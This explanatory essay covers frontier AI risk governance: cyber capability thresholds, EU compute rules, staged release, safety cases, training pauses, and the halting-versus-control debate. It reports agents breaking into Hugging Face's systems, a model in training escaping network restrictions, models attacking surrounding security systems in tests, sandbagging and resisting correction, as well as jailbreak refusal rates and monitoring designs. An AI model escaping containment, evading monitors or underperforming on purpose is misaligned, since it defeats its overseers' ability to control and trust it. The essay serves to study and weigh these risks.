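| 1 September | Astra | Critical | Planned a release with its advanced cyber functions limited to a few testers at first |

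In February, OpenAI had no definite proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold. It considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient, partly because its simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. Irregular's results suggest that the model may have been below the threshold. A company that restricts models without definite proof will sometimes restrict a harmless one, but if it waits for proof, a real attack may provide it. At the High level, the precaution seems justified, since most users can continue their work.

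The August decision was more disruptive because it affected development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work on Astra that fell short of the company's new security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts had Astra examine a well-defended browser and operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

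OpenAI had less time to prepare than it expected. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it was still rewriting the document in August 2026. OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs the tests, decides what the results mean and loses money if it delays a release. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more careful than the competitor.

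Anthropic took a similar approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy at the time had thresholds for such weapons and for automating AI research, but not for cyberattacks, which Anthropic listed for further investigation. A model could therefore have reached OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds. Companies have to choose in advance which capabilities to watch, so they need to forecast what kinds of danger to expect, even if they don't forecast when.

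### Training compute and forecasts in EU rules

The EU's AI Act uses a simpler test to identify the general-purpose models that need the most oversight. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters stays just under the limit with 15 trillion training tokens (9 × 10^24 operations) and exceeds it with 20 trillion (1.2 × 10^25).

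Developers can calculate this number before training begins, unlike the result of any capability test. But it is a poor guide to what a system can do once people add to it. Adding a tool requires no further training, and developers have learned to get far better mathematical reasoning out of small models than they could in 2022. The Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can also designate models below the limit. The criteria include the kinds of input and output a model handles, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers compliance with the Act, says the company's own thresholds do not depend on legal limits on compute.

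A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the Act. Under the code, developers with the riskiest models should define levels of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and other people's forecasts. Developers also have to explain their assumptions and uncertainty. The code does not call for predictions of what each new capacity will add.

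This is a sensible use of forecasts, because a company whose estimate is wrong by a year may prepare too early or too late, but it still has to test the model. The code also asks for lighter tests between the full evaluations, at points that companies can define by criteria such as training compute, stage of development or the tools a model has access to. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It also has to revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or if new integrations increase the risk.

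### What a test before release can miss

A company tests a model with one set of tools and memory, and users may later give it better ones. OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best harness available at the time. It still treats any single test as a lower bound on what people will be able to get from the model. The first result can be far below the model's real limit. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly triple after two settings were changed.

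Internet access is another example. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex, its programming agent, without it. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves, so OpenAI let them choose which sites the agent could visit for each project. The connected agent could download missing software, but it could also encounter malicious instructions on a web page or leak passwords. Tests of the disconnected agent could not have covered these risks.

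Some thresholds depend on equipment as well as on the model. A model counts as Critical in biology if, when connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A developer cannot tell whether a model meets this threshold by testing the model alone, because that depends partly on laboratories that other people may build.

AI systems may also be more capable together than apart. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that cooperation let agents reach milestones they could not have reached alone. Testers who examine one agent at a time would miss such a capability. Testing several agents together would help, but developers cannot try every group size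 and every way of dividing the work.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's simulated networks contain less clutter than real ones, so attacks are easier to plan. A model may also look safer than it is by deliberately doing worse in a test than in normal use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework recommends working around sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. That is reasonable, but if the estimate is too cautious, every model will cross the threshold and the test will no longer distinguish between them.

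### Withholding a capacity or releasing it in stages

The simplest response to an unpredictable capacity is to withhold it. A system without internet access can't do a job that requires it, however intelligent the system is. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment so that engineers can find weaknesses.

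This safeguard works only if the barrier holds. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that on 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. People can also supply what a developer withholds. For example, a user can copy a program that a disconnected model has written and run it on another computer, which is slower but may be good enough.

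Withholding a skill that a model has already learned is harder. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the skill in place. In tests with prompts designed to overcome this training, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, someone who tried eight times would succeed about half the time if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and uses separate programs to detect misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* reports that the company also sent suspicious requests to a less capable model when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

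These measures also affect legitimate users. A security engineer looking for flaws in her own company's software may write much the same requests as an attacker, and OpenAI warns that its safeguards will sometimes stop such work. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, then to more people who defend computer systems. This would give defenders some time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

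Releasing a model in stages also lets a developer see some effects it did not predict, but small trials often miss rare problems. If one user in 10,000 would find a way to cause serious harm, a trial with 500 typical users would have only about a 5% chance of including one. The chance is even lower if the developer selects people it trusts. Staged release is therefore better at finding common problems, such as an agent that often deletes the wrong files, than at ruling out catastrophic misuse.

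The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, so a staged process that starts with the first outside user starts too late. OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages (research, use by its own employees, and use by others) and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

Retesting after every change would catch more problems but be expensive, and developers often don't know what users have connected to a model. It would make sense to run short tests after most changes and full tests after changes that affect the known bottleneck. For example, if a model finds flaws reliably but plans badly, a new planning tool deserves more testing than a better list of flaws.

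Continuous monitoring can cover some of the time between tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, and it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. A large company can afford that, but 30 minutes is a long time when an AI system can make many attempts a minute.

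### Safety cases and temporary pauses

Threshold tests check for signs of danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where accidents can kill many people. The context is part of the argument, so a safety case for a programming agent without internet access would no longer apply once the agent could use the internet.

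OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea from release to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the first guidelines, which say developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep records that agents cannot alter. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training.

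A safety case for a training run has to account for uncertainty about what the training will produce. If the developer argues that the model will be too weak to cause harm, the argument fails as soon as training or a new tool adds the missing capability. It is safer to argue that the model will have no way to reach the outside world, since this doesn't require forecasting how capable it will become. But the barriers isolating the model must then hold even though nobody knows how good it will be at breaking them.

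The developer could also argue that the model will not try to cause harm. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging about Astra, but less so if Astra could detect that it was being tested, and it is weak evidence of how the next model will behave.

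OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In 2024, Anthropic researchers similarly considered a mathematical guarantee of safety probably infeasible, but thought a safety case should still give a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Even an incomplete case is useful if it shows which assumption to test next.

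A developer that can't make a convincing case can stop. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) after pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

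These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its work at considerable cost. But they were short, OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume, and its competitors were free to continue. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on capability. Unlike a company's own framework, such rules could apply to all American developers.

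### The case for halting

Yudkowsky and Soares think these measures are not nearly enough. In their book, they argue that developers grow AI systems by training them and do not understand the result well enough to choose its goals. A system may behave well in training because this earns rewards, then pursue something different when it has more options. If it became much more intelligent than people, it could resist any attempt to correct it. Developers would have to test their methods on weaker systems, and could not try again if those methods failed on a stronger one.

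Since nobody knows which improvement would produce such a system, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race towards it everywhere. They propose an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor all large collections of AI chips. As a rough limit, they suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient, because better algorithms could make a small number of chips dangerous.

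Because it is hard to predict what a new capacity will add, one part of this argument is stronger. If developers can't tell which step is dangerous, stopping well before the danger is safer than relying on a test to detect it in time. But the same difficulty makes it hard to be confident that the next few steps would lead to a system nobody could control. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that outcomes can be easier to predict than the route to them, as in chess. That kind of prediction requires knowing what the system is trying to achieve, so their conclusion depends on their claim about goals, which needs separate evidence.

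A halt would also be hard to define. Limits on chips and training would not stop people from giving existing models better tools and memory, which can make them much more capable. Monitoring the chips that run models would catch some of this, but inspectors would have to judge what people were using the chips for. A halt long enough to make advanced AI safe would delay its benefits, such as new medicines for people who are ill now.

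### The case for controlling power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take almost the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than from intelligence. Humans became powerful enough to alter the planet through technology, not by growing larger brains in the last few thousand years. An AI system's power likewise depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do.

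On this view, the way to control AI is to limit its permissions, monitor its actions and build in mechanisms that shut it down if something goes wrong. Engineers already do this with other software and machinery. For example, a company might let an AI system recommend payments but require an employee to approve any above $10,000. This limit would work even if the company had badly underestimated the system's intelligence, as long as the system could not get around it by splitting up a payment or deceiving the employee.

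Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly enough for people to observe them and respond, because a new method has to become a useful product and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise production around it. Hospitals and airlines will be slower still to let AI make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer making society more resilient to accidents and misuse to restricting AI to a few organisations, which could become dangerous points of failure.

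Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the evidence that capability depends heavily on resources, and it gives developers something practical to do without an accurate forecast. It is weakest for cyberattacks, because an attacker can use AI against a hospital that hasn't adopted AI itself. OpenAI went from its first model treated as High to its first Critical one in just under seven months, much less time than many organisations need to replace vulnerable software. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders use the same tools to find flaws first, but an attacker may need only one important flaw that a defender hasn't repaired.

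The incidents of 2026 also challenge the idea that people decide how much power a system has. Nobody gave the agents permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, and in September a model obtained internet access that OpenAI had tried to deny it. Both failures look like ordinary security mistakes that engineers can fix, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a more intelligent system will find mistakes its engineers have overlooked.

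Self-improvement would make this disagreement more urgent, because AI that did its own research could leave people less time to observe each change. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Both sides could support that restriction, though Yudkowsky and Soares would stop much earlier.

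OpenAI's attempts to get its models to break out of their training environment could provide better evidence. If each new model escapes after engineers have fixed every weakness the last one found, developers will have little reason to think they can limit a system's power while its intelligence grows. A long run of failed escapes would strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case, as long as the models used their full capabilities.
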